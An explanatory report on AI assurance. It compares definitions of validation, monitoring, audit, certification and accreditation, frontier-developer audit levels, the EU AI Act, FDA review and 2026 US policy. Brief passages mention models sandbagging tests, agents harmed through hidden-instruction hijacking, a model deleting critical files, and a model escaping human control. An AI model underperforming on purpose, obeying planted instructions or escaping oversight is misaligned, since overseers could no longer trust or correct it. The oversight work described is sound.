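# Assurance for AI systems: validation, monitoring, accreditation and accountability

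## What AI assurance is and who does what

AI assurance is the work of gathering, checking and communicating evidence about an AI system so that other people have justified confidence in it. Those people may be a hospital that wants to buy the system, a regulator that oversees its use, or patients who had no say in the purchase. Few of them can inspect the system themselves, and the seller's word alone is weak evidence. Assurance borrows its methods and vocabulary from financial audit, product certification and safety engineering, which use terms inconsistently with one another.

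### How the definitions differ

*Introduction to AI assurance* (UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Measuring means collecting data on how a system performs. Evaluating means judging its risks and effects, for instance against benchmarks in technical standards. Communicating can involve anything from an internal dashboard to a public certificate.

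A month later the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on information policy, published its own definition. Its *Glossary of Terms* (2024) defines assurance as the product of practices that can justify confidence that a system works in its setting in a trustworthy way and as its makers claim. NTIA distinguishes assurance from accountability, the process of holding organisations answerable for the risks and harms of their systems. Assurance provides information for that process, while regulators, courts and the market usually decide the consequences.

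MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, defines assurance more broadly. *AI Assurance* (Robbins, Eris and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for discovering, assessing and managing risk throughout a system's life, so that the system works effectively and benefits its stakeholders. Managing risk includes reducing it, so repairing a fault counts as assurance under MITRE's definition. Under the British and NTIA definitions, assurance produces the evidence, and somebody then has to act on it.

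Definitions of AI assurance also vary across the wider literature. According to *The AI Assurance Landscape (v1.0)*, by Ward, Stanley and colleagues, governments, companies and non-profits have published more than 50 frameworks and over 500 reports on the subject. Ward and colleagues reviewed about 50 of these documents and often found conflicting or missing definitions. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute told a conference of accountants that no fixed definition exists, according to *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025) from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). At the same event, Tim McGarr of the British Standards Institution (BSI) said that his organisation usually prefers the phrase "conformity assessment", the procedure that shows whether a product meets legal or technical requirements.

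### One tool, six kinds of check

In an invented example, a hospital in England wants to buy a tool that flags signs of pneumonia on chest X-rays so that radiologists read those films first. The company that built the tool is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer. The developer says the tool flagged 92% of pneumonia cases in its own trial. It also sets operating limits, or stated conditions of use, which restrict the tool to X-rays of adults standing upright.

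Verification means checking whether a statement is true. In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, the term can apply to claims about results already obtained, such as the 92 in 100. An assessor, the person or firm doing the checking, recounts the results from the trial records. The evidence is a report that confirms or corrects the figure, and the hospital's purchasing team relies on it to compare suppliers. Engineers also use the word for testing a system against its written requirements.

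Validation tests whether the tool meets the hospital's needs on its own patients. The radiology department runs it on several thousand old films with known diagnoses. Suppose it flags only 84 cases in 100, because many patients are too ill to stand and the bedside machine takes poorer pictures. The tool then falls short at this hospital, even though the developer's figure was true. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework for radiology departments, puts this kind of offline test before any limited trial. RAD Magazine's *From procurement to post-market surveillance* also recommends "shadow mode", in which the tool reads live films but clinicians do not act on its output. The department's test report goes to the clinical director, who decides whether to switch the tool on.

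Frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models, are harder to validate because they have no single use to test. Szpruch called the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards, the reports it issues with its models, useful but very generic. Buyers still have to test a model for their intended use.

Monitoring means measuring the tool's behaviour and effects while staff use it. It is mainly meant to detect drift, a change in inputs, users or surroundings that makes earlier test results unreliable. A new scanner can cause drift, and so can radiologists who begin to skim the films the tool did not flag. *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (Royal College of Radiologists, 2024) assigns surveillance after sale to industry but accepts that hospitals need their own as well. In a later consultation draft, the College advised departments to make one person responsible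 for monitoring, with regular reports to the clinical director. The clinical director relies on the missed cases and incidents in those reports to withdraw the tool if necessary, and the developer relies on them to repair it.

An audit checks a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports the findings. A year after the purchase, the hospital's board might ask an outside firm whether staff followed the agreed procedure and whether the version now running is the one the department tested. The board relies on the firm's report, and a regulator may ask to see it.

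Certification is a formal statement by an independent body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. If a developer makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC calls it a "declaration". BSI certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A hospital can learn from this certificate that a developer runs an orderly process, but not how many cases the developer's tool misses. A certificate is also not a legal guarantee by itself.

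Accreditation is formal recognition that a body that assesses others is competent and impartial. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) examines and accredits certification bodies and laboratories so that others can rely on their certificates. The nearest equivalent for individual practitioners is professional registration, which is entry on a public register of people who meet a standard and are bound by a code of conduct.

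American radiologists use "accreditation" differently, to mean the approval of a hospital department. The American College of Radiology expects its council to approve a programme of this kind for AI in spring 2027, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM: Quality management needed for successful use of imaging AI*. The college already awards a badge, ARCH-AI, to departments with a governance group, an inventory of tools, local testing and monitoring. Organisations attest to having these controls, according to AHRA's *ARCH-AI and Assess-AI*, so the badge is based on what ISO/IEC calls a declaration.

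### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked. A developer's own trial of its system is a first-party check, even if a consultant runs it under the developer's control. A hospital's validation of the system is a second-party check, because the hospital has an interest in it as a user. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the system as a user.

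Writers on AI give the same terms other meanings, and they disagree mostly about how to classify assessors whom the developer pays. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) follows the older convention and counts an independent firm hired to do the assessment as a third party, but adds that some people would not call a paid firm "external". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) reserves "third party" for organisations with no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the same distinction in different terms.

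| Source | Independent firm that the developer hires | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Third party | Second party, as a representative of users |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | Second party | Third party, if independent and without a contract |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | External auditor | Third party |

A reader who sees the phrase "third-party audit" needs to find out whether the assessor belongs to the developer or the deployer, and who pays for the audit. In the plainest usage, a third party belongs to neither organisation, but it may still depend on the developer's fees.

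### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants grade how much confidence a report can support. Their general standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Under it, a practitioner gathers evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise intended users' confidence in information that somebody has measured against criteria. The evidence must be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The users must include someone other than the party responsible for the subject matter.

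For reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and then gives a positively worded opinion. ICAEW's *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance* gives model wording in which management's assertion is, "in our opinion", reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner does fewer tests or draws smaller samples, and the conclusion is worded negatively, saying that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate a material misstatement. For the claim of 92 in 100, reasonable assurance might mean re-reading a large sample of the trial's films, and limited assurance might mean interviewing the trial staff and checking the totals. Some risk of error remains in both cases.

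Limited assurance ranges from clearly more than inconsequential to just short of reasonable assurance, so ICAEW urges practitioners to describe in plain English what they did. It gives the example of a carbon footprint that one person has worked out on a spreadsheet, with no double-entry books to check it against. Much evidence about AI systems is more like that spreadsheet than a set of company accounts. The British, NTIA and MITRE definitions contain no common scale of confidence, and under MITRE's process each project sets the level it will accept, so two reports that both offer "assurance" may rest on very different amounts of work.

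### Where the practice comes from

Finance has spent more than 200 years building its approach to assurance, Mark Cankett of the accounting firm Deloitte told the ICAEW conference. AI assurance took from finance the idea of an independent practitioner who reports to outsiders, and from product safety the language of certificates. The ISO/IEC vocabulary began as a few terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods, became a separate standard in 2004, and gained definitions of validation and verification only in 2020.

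Safety engineers start from hazards. Robbins and colleagues build on safety engineering standards, including ISO 14971 on risk management and IEC 61508 on functional safety. The same tradition produced the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a given use in a given setting. Staff at the US Defense Department and MITRE have applied this approach to military AI. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) organises assurance around claims and the grounds for believing them. These different origins partly explain the rival definitions. The British definition would be familiar to an accountant and MITRE's to a safety engineer, while NTIA drew on both.

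Britain was early in treating AI assurance as an industry that a government could help to build. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2021), in *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, set out the plan in December 2021. The centre, then a government advisory body, described two obstacles. The information problem is to judge reliably whether a system deserves trust, and the communication problem is to get that judgement to the people who need it, at a level they can use. The roadmap named six areas for work:

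- demand for assurance from the organisations that build, buy and use AI
- a competitive market of providers
- common standards, above all for measurement and for management
- a profession, or some other means of "checking the checkers"
- regulation that sets requirements an assessor can test
- independent research

The centre's model was the cyber security industry, which it said employed 43,000 people full-time in Britain in 2019. It found the existing AI assurance market fragmented and mostly focused on developers' needs, and hoped for a thriving one within five years, by December 2026. It thought it was too early to choose between accredited firms and a chartered profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) later favoured a profession for the near term.

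### Assurance and audit

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes assurance from auditing in three ways, though many people use the terms interchangeably. Audits look at a system's outcomes, whereas assurance also looks at the process that led to them. Audits mostly come after deployment, while assurance continues throughout the system's life. Audits also tend to be punitive and look for faults, while assurance involves working with the people involved to fix them. An auditor of the pneumonia tool would count the cases it missed, and an assurance team would also ask how the developer chose the training X-rays, ideally before the tool was finished.

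Other researchers, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, apply "audit" to much of what Kim and colleagues call assurance. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) uses both words in its title. The confusion goes back at least to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), which uses "audit" for both a review of compliance and an experiment that looks for bias by feeding a system matched inputs, such as two equal CVs with different names. The centre responded in *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021) by dividing assurance into two kinds. Compliance assurance compares a system with a standard and needs an independent third party. Risk assurance is an open-ended review of what might go wrong, which the organisation can do itself.

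The Carnegie Mellon distinction is useful, but older fields draw it differently. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, an audit can examine a process or a management system as well as a product. The IAASB treats the audit of accounts as one kind of assurance engagement and excludes consulting from assurance, so accountants would not count an assurance team's help in repairing a system as assurance. The sources mostly agree, however, that an audit is one part of assurance.

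### Four views and six questions

People disagree about how far assurance can manage the risks of AI, and agreeing on terms would not settle this. Some favour independent assessors who belong to a recognised profession, as accountants do. Others want the law to require approval and checks, because companies may not seek them voluntarily. Others trust the companies that build and run the systems to check them, since they have the access and the technical knowledge. Sceptics argue that assurance cannot be relied on so heavily, and that doing so may give unsafe systems unearned credibility.

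Six questions divide these views:

1. Does testing before deployment predict performance in use?
2. Can monitoring find failures in time to act?
3. Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?
4. Does accreditation make assessors and practitioners more reliable?
5. Who answers when an assured system fails?
6. When should an organisation not use an AI system at all?

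## The case for independent assurance by a recognised profession

Most investors buy a company's shares without inspecting its books. They rely on an auditor who has seen the books, belongs to a regulated profession and publishes a signed opinion. Supporters of independent AI assurance want a similar arrangement, in which expert third parties examine confidential evidence and publish conclusions that outsiders can use.

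*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed case for independent audits of the companies that build frontier models. Auditors would have deep access to non-public information, which they would use to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. The paper's 48 contributors do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. They include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate frontier models, and of a start-up that certifies AI products, so some of them would gain from a larger market for audits.

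### Why outsiders need access

A developer knows its own system best, but it also profits from releasing it early. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release prematurely. Even without that pressure, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts and may not foresee every danger its system poses outside the company. The paper cites a warning from aviation, where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety concerns before the Boeing 737 MAX disasters.

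Some evidence suggests that outside testers help. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Both are government bodies, so these cases are stronger evidence for giving outsiders early access than for a private profession.

Auditors would need such access even if developers published more information. Developers have good reason to keep some details secret, because a full account of a model's safeguards would help people defeat them. They also run some models only inside the company, or supply particular customers with versions that have fewer safeguards, and nobody can learn about those by testing the public product. An auditor can read the confidential record, give the full report to the board and sometimes a regulator, and publish a redacted version. Companies already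 share secrets on controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to break into their networks.

Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and keep enough specialists to do this work themselves, or adapt fast enough to new kinds of AI model. They also worry about giving one institution too much power over AI. They propose a system "predominantly private in execution but publicly overseen", in which the state sets minimum requirements for auditors and punishes negligent work. They base it on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. NTIA drew a similar idea from public comments on AI accountability, including boards that would train auditors, assess their qualifications and settle conflicts of interest. The UK government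 also plans to build an AI assurance profession.

The case for independent audits is also economic. A single credible audit can serve many buyers, who would otherwise each have to investigate the same model. Audits would also let a careful developer prove that it is careful. Without them, a careless rival can make the same claims at less expense. Insurers could use the findings to set premiums. But audits cost money, so if only some developers take part, those that refuse gain an advantage.

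Financial audit is an imperfect model. Enron and the German payments company Wirecard collapsed after their auditors failed to expose fraud. Brundage and colleagues trace such failures partly to auditors' dependence on a few large clients, and they want alternatives to payment by the audited company. They also note a persistent "expectations gap" between the public, who believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who promise much less.

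### What a frontier audit would cover

The proposal directs auditors to four categories of risk:

- intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, fraud or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as a system that permanently deletes critical files
- failures of information security, such as theft of customers' data or of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves
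- emergent social phenomena, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot

To check the list, Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and near misses. The categories covered every entry except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. Although the list fits these past incidents, it may still miss new kinds of failure. Brundage and colleagues also deliberately excluded gradual effects on society, such as the loss of skills as people leave more of their thinking to AI.

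Auditors would examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one system can give a false picture of the company's overall risk. An audit of a flagship chatbot could miss a riskier model that staff use internally. A developer can also change what a system does without changing the model, for instance by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter, so an earlier test may not describe the current product. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using other software. A company may also guard its public service closely but leave the model's weights exposed, and a thief could then run the model with no safeguards.

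Auditors would look at hardware and governance as well as models. Records of computing use can reveal a large, undisclosed training run. Interviews and decision records show who can stop a release, and whether staff follow the written procedure when a deadline is close.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Accountants offer limited or reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level.

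**AAL-1** provides limited assurance. Assessors query several versions of one system through an API, the interface other software uses to reach a model. They can switch some safety filters on and off, read the model's written reasoning, see a few internal documents and interview key staff. They mostly accept the company's statements without verifying them. After three weeks they might report finding no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks, but they could not rule out that the company has a more dangerous system elsewhere or hid something from them. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level, although they accept that some other fields would not call such work an audit.

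At **AAL-2, moderate assurance**, assessors gain a partial view of the model's internal workings over several months and can remove all its safeguards. They see samples of training logs, records of computing power and past incidents, and the company's unredacted safety cases (assurance cases about safety). They interview staff across several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. They can then report that they reproduced the company's internal tests of the model's capabilities and that the company followed its own procedure for that release. They still assume that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them.

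At **AAL-3 (high assurance)**, the lead auditor stays for years, with full access to every model, the training data and internal messages about safety. The auditor may examine any decision as the company makes it. Automated monitoring tracks releases and the use of computing power, which would let the auditor state that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. This conclusion depends on the monitoring equipment working as intended and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. A company that tampered with the equipment, or colluded with others, might escape detection.

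At AAL-4, the very high assurance level, several independently selected teams audit a company and assume that it is well funded and will try to cheat. They inspect sites at short notice, take apart sample chips to look for tampering and use logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. The auditors could confirm that the company obeyed agreed restrictions even if it had tried to evade them. They would have to assume only that well-studied cryptography is secure and that nobody had used a wholly new method of evasion. The idea comes from arms control, and one suggested use is verifying an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

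The paper gives rough costs, with "very high uncertainty", and estimates of when each level might be ready.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
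| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, infeasible for now because the tools and institutions are missing. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing power, which is technically hard. AAL-3 also calls for cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model, and AAL-4 for hardware that can attest to what it has run. Secure access is at an early stage. OpenMined, a non-profit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to try software that protects both sides' secrets, but only on small systems outside commercial use. There is no agreement on how large a change to a model should cancel an earlier finding. AAL-3 also needs several accredited auditors, an oversight body that can inspect their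 work and a source of payment other than the audited company.

When the paper appeared, ordinary practice was well below even AAL-2. Most evaluators had the same access as any customer, and their assessments were one-off snapshots. This gap weakens the case for relying on audits soon. The argument for outside auditors rests largely on the developer's motive to cut corners or mislead, yet an AAL-2 auditor still has to assume that the company is not deceiving anyone, so the audits that could be available soonest are better suited to catching carelessness than dishonesty.

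### A procedure for ordinary AI systems

Most organisations that need assurance are not frontier developers, and few could pay $300,000 for it. The Carnegie Mellon framework from Kim and colleagues is for everyday systems, which an assessor can examine at any stage from the first proposal to monitoring in use. It has four parts:

1. **Responsibility matrix.** The assessor uses a grid that sets out who should do what at each stage. It includes leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the communities that the system affects. For the pneumonia tool in the earlier example, the grid might show that the developer chooses the training X-rays, the radiology department tests the tool locally and the clinical director decides whether to switch it on.
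2. **Interviews.** Each group answers its own set of questions, which test whether its members did what the matrix expects of them. The assessor might ask the clinical director what evidence supported the decision, and ask radiologists whether anyone had consulted them.
3. **Maturity matrix.** The assessor rates the system against a rubric of good practice for every stage. The ratings cover both the process and its results, so the assessor also examines data, models and test records.
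4. **Report.** A template adapted from business accounting sets out the findings and recommends improvements.

The framework defines a third party more loosely than usual. It requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, so colleagues from another department could qualify.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two real systems, one that tags business documents for later processing at a large private company and one that helps a government agency allocate housing assistance. They then interviewed six experts with practical experience of AI assurance, auditing or governance. They report early evidence that the framework is sound and comprehensive, that people can use it in different kinds of organisation, and that it finds problems specific to the system under review. In the trials, they also found that assessors need room to adapt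 the procedure and that the timing of an assessment matters.

Two trials can show that a procedure is workable and finds problems, but not how often it misses them. The researchers who designed the framework also applied it, so the trials do not show whether another assessor would reach the same findings. The six experts gave their impressions of how usable and effective the framework was, which is weaker evidence than results from using it themselves. Kim and colleagues accept that a one-off review might find similar problems, but argue that the benefit of a standard method is consistent expectations and comparable results. They call for larger and longer studies, and do not claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes. Whether it does matters for the whole profession, because assessors who cannot check every output often have to judge a system by how its makers built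 it.

### Accountants enter the market

Accountants already have professional safeguards that AI assessors mostly lack. US accountants need a licence, have to be independent of the organisations they assure, and review one another's work. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the Peer Review Board of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has issued guidance on the risks in SOC 2 examinations, a common type of engagement. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the journal that the profession's credibility and skills leave it well placed to assess AI systems, though the AICPA has an interest in new work for its members.

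In October 2026 the AICPA partnered with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) to offer a certification for AI. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). AIUC is a start-up that announced $15 million in funding in July 2025 and wants to provide insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*.

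The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes an offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's standard, AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, a licensed independent accountant assesses an organisation's controls over its information systems. For a company that sells an AI agent, these might include rules about which employees can read customers' data. Sound controls do not show how the agent itself behaves, so AIUC-1 adds technical tests. According to Schellman, an audit firm that works with AIUC, these tests involve thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. The audit firm contributes its experience of gathering evidence, and AIUC carries out the technical evaluations.

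This division of labour partly answers the objection that accountants cannot test AI. Quarterly tests also suit agents better than a yearly examination, because a developer may replace the underlying model several times in a year. But they leave gaps of up to three months, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The accountants' part of the work may also change, because within days of the launch the AICPA was consulting on revisions to the SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026).

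AIUC-1 was in use before the joint offering. KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agents, which interviews staff to collect their expertise, had passed certification after more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented facts and for attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions. Aisha Tahirkheli of KPMG called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said that it does not eliminate risks, according to CFO Dive. AIUC's several roles give it conflicting incentives. A company that insures agents has reason to test them hard because it loses money when they fail, but one that sells certificates also has reason to keep its customers happy.

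In 2024 the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that more than 500 firms sold AI assurance in the UK and added about £1 billion a year to the economy. It thought the figure could pass £6 billion by 2035 if Britain removed obstacles to growth. These estimates come from a government that wants the industry to grow, and the total depends on what counts as assurance. They also do not show how many of the firms could audit a frontier developer, and Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts for that work as small.

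## The case for approval and checks required by law

Job applicants have no say in whether an employer uses software to rank them, or in who tests that software. The employer and the developer make those choices, but an applicant who is wrongly rejected bears the harm. Competition between assessors does little for applicants because they are not the assessors' customers. Supporters of legal duties want a public authority to set the checks on behalf of people in this position.

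Voluntary schemes also tend to miss the worst firms, because a careless developer can decline an audit. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a voluntary federal scheme could leave gaps in coverage if major developers stay out.

An auditor who finds a serious fault can end the contract or refuse to sign a report, but only a public authority can block a sale, order a recall or compel a company to hand over its test records. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that companies racing to ship products also decide whether those products are safe. Drug makers, by contrast, must run clinical trials under rules from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

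Private assessors can carry out checks required by law. *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, argues for mandatory vetting of frontier models and accepts either a government body or licensed private firms as the checker. Developers could not opt out, as they can under the voluntary approach.

### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers systems in many sectors. Apart from the uses it bans outright, its strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. For software that ranks job applicants, the procedure has five steps:

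1. The developer classifies the system. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. A developer may conclude that a system on the list poses no significant risk, perhaps because it does only a narrow clerical task. It then has to record its reasons, register the system and show the record to the authorities on request. Software that profiles people, as this product does, cannot use the exemption.
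2. The developer compiles a technical file. This describes the system's design, training data, test results, known risks and arrangements for human oversight, in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the system complies.
3. The developer checks the system against the Act's requirements. It also confirms that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing and correction, meets the Act's rules. No outsider takes part.
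4. The developer signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark.
5. The developer registers itself and the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public.

A substantial change to the system means a new assessment. After sale, the developer also has to monitor how the system performs.

Some systems need a check by a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has designated as competent. Within Annex III, this applies only to biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Even their developers can do the check themselves if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a technical way to meet the law.

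AI inside a product already covered by EU safety law is assessed under that product's own procedure. If the developer of the pneumonia tool sold it in the EU, a notified body would check it against the AI Act's requirements as part of its medical device assessment. That body could ask for the training and test data and run its own tests. If it could not verify compliance any other way, it could also demand access to the trained model. Outside auditors of frontier developers usually have to negotiate for such access.

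The EU has postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, days before the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply. It attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

| System | Who does the check | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The developer | 2 December 2027 |
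| Biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body, or the developer if it fully applies harmonised standards | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under listed EU safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever checks the product under its own law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus also reduced what the rules cover. Components that only assist users, improve performance or add convenience no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Machinery moves to a separate regime, and the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements for it by August 2028. A developer that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the start date can generally keep selling the same model without a new assessment until it significantly changes the design. This spares developers from recertifying old products, but gives them a reason to launch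 early and avoid changing the design.

The European procedure therefore only partly supports the case for legal duties. The rejected job applicant still depends on the developer's own check, but a named company has taken formal responsibility for the result, and an authority can demand the documentation and take the product off the market. Whether this makes systems safer is unknown, because no developer has yet had to complete the procedure under the high-risk rules.

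### How the FDA authorises medical AI

The FDA has regulated software as a medical device for much longer, so its practice is a better example of how compulsory review works. It reviews AI for diagnosis or treatment through three main routes, and the evidence it asks for depends on the risk and on whether a similar device already exists.

| Route | Devices | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|---|
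| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device: the same intended use, and no technical difference that raises new questions of safety or effectiveness |
| De Novo classification | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given controls that the FDA sets for that kind of device |
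| Premarket approval | The highest-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials |

The great majority of AI medical devices have reached the US market through 510(k) clearance, which is based on similarity to an earlier device. The evidence for software that reads scans is often its accuracy on stored images, without a trial of whether patients do better when doctors use it.

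A De Novo decision can allow later devices to be cleared by comparison with the first. In 2018 the FDA authorised software from the company Viz.ai that alerts specialists to suspected strokes on brain scans. That decision created a new category, and other developers of software that moves urgent scans up the queue could then compare their products with Viz.ai's. The developer of the pneumonia tool could probably do the same. This saves repeated work when the devices are alike. But if each device in a long chain differs slightly from the one before, the latest may have little in common with the device that the FDA first examined closely.

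Medical software is a closer precedent for an "FDA for AI" than the drug trials that proponents often have in mind, as in Tech Policy Press. The FDA requires much less of most AI devices than of new drugs, but the developer still has to submit its evidence to the agency, which can ask for more or refuse. In Europe, by contrast, the developer of recruitment software can declare its own product fit for sale.

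### The June 2026 order and the export controls

The United States has no general equivalent of the European procedure. Its federal government began to focus on frontier models after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model apparently able to find weaknesses in the world's software. President Trump planned to sign an order on AI oversight on 21 May but cancelled the event, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order*, 2026). An earlier outline included a request that developers give 90 days' access to their models before release (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026).

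Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), shortened this to at most 30 days. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licences or permits for new models.

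Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, welcomed the order's framework as a basis for a workable system but criticised it for not making participation mandatory. The order also leaves much out, even for developers who take part. Its tests concern cyber capabilities, so a model's potential to help build a biological weapon, for example, would not bring it within the framework.

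Ten days later the government showed that it could act without the framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew the models from the public altogether until 1 July. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

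Adam Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although no single one does. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, he contends that OpenAI could hardly treat the government's request as optional after what had happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the political right, reached the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The comparison fairly describes how the two companies had to behave, but a licence normally comes with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power.

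The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, is suing for information about it, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The text was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered or who had access to it.

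Supporters of legal duties can cite the episode as proof that a government can halt a release within days, which no auditor can do. It also shows why they want a statute. Without one, a developer cannot know in advance what evidence would satisfy the government, and the public cannot tell whether officials stopped a model because it was dangerous or because they were in a dispute with its developer. In this case, the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon contract.

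### Bills for independent verification

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which proposes a system with published rules. The draft defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates have revenue of more than $500 million a year.

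These companies would have to hire an "independent verification organisation", a private assessor licensed by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the assessor would audit them twice a year. It would check whether the developer had obeyed the law and whether its precautions against catastrophic risk were adequate. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from certain causes. These include help with weapons of mass destruction and a model's escape from human control.

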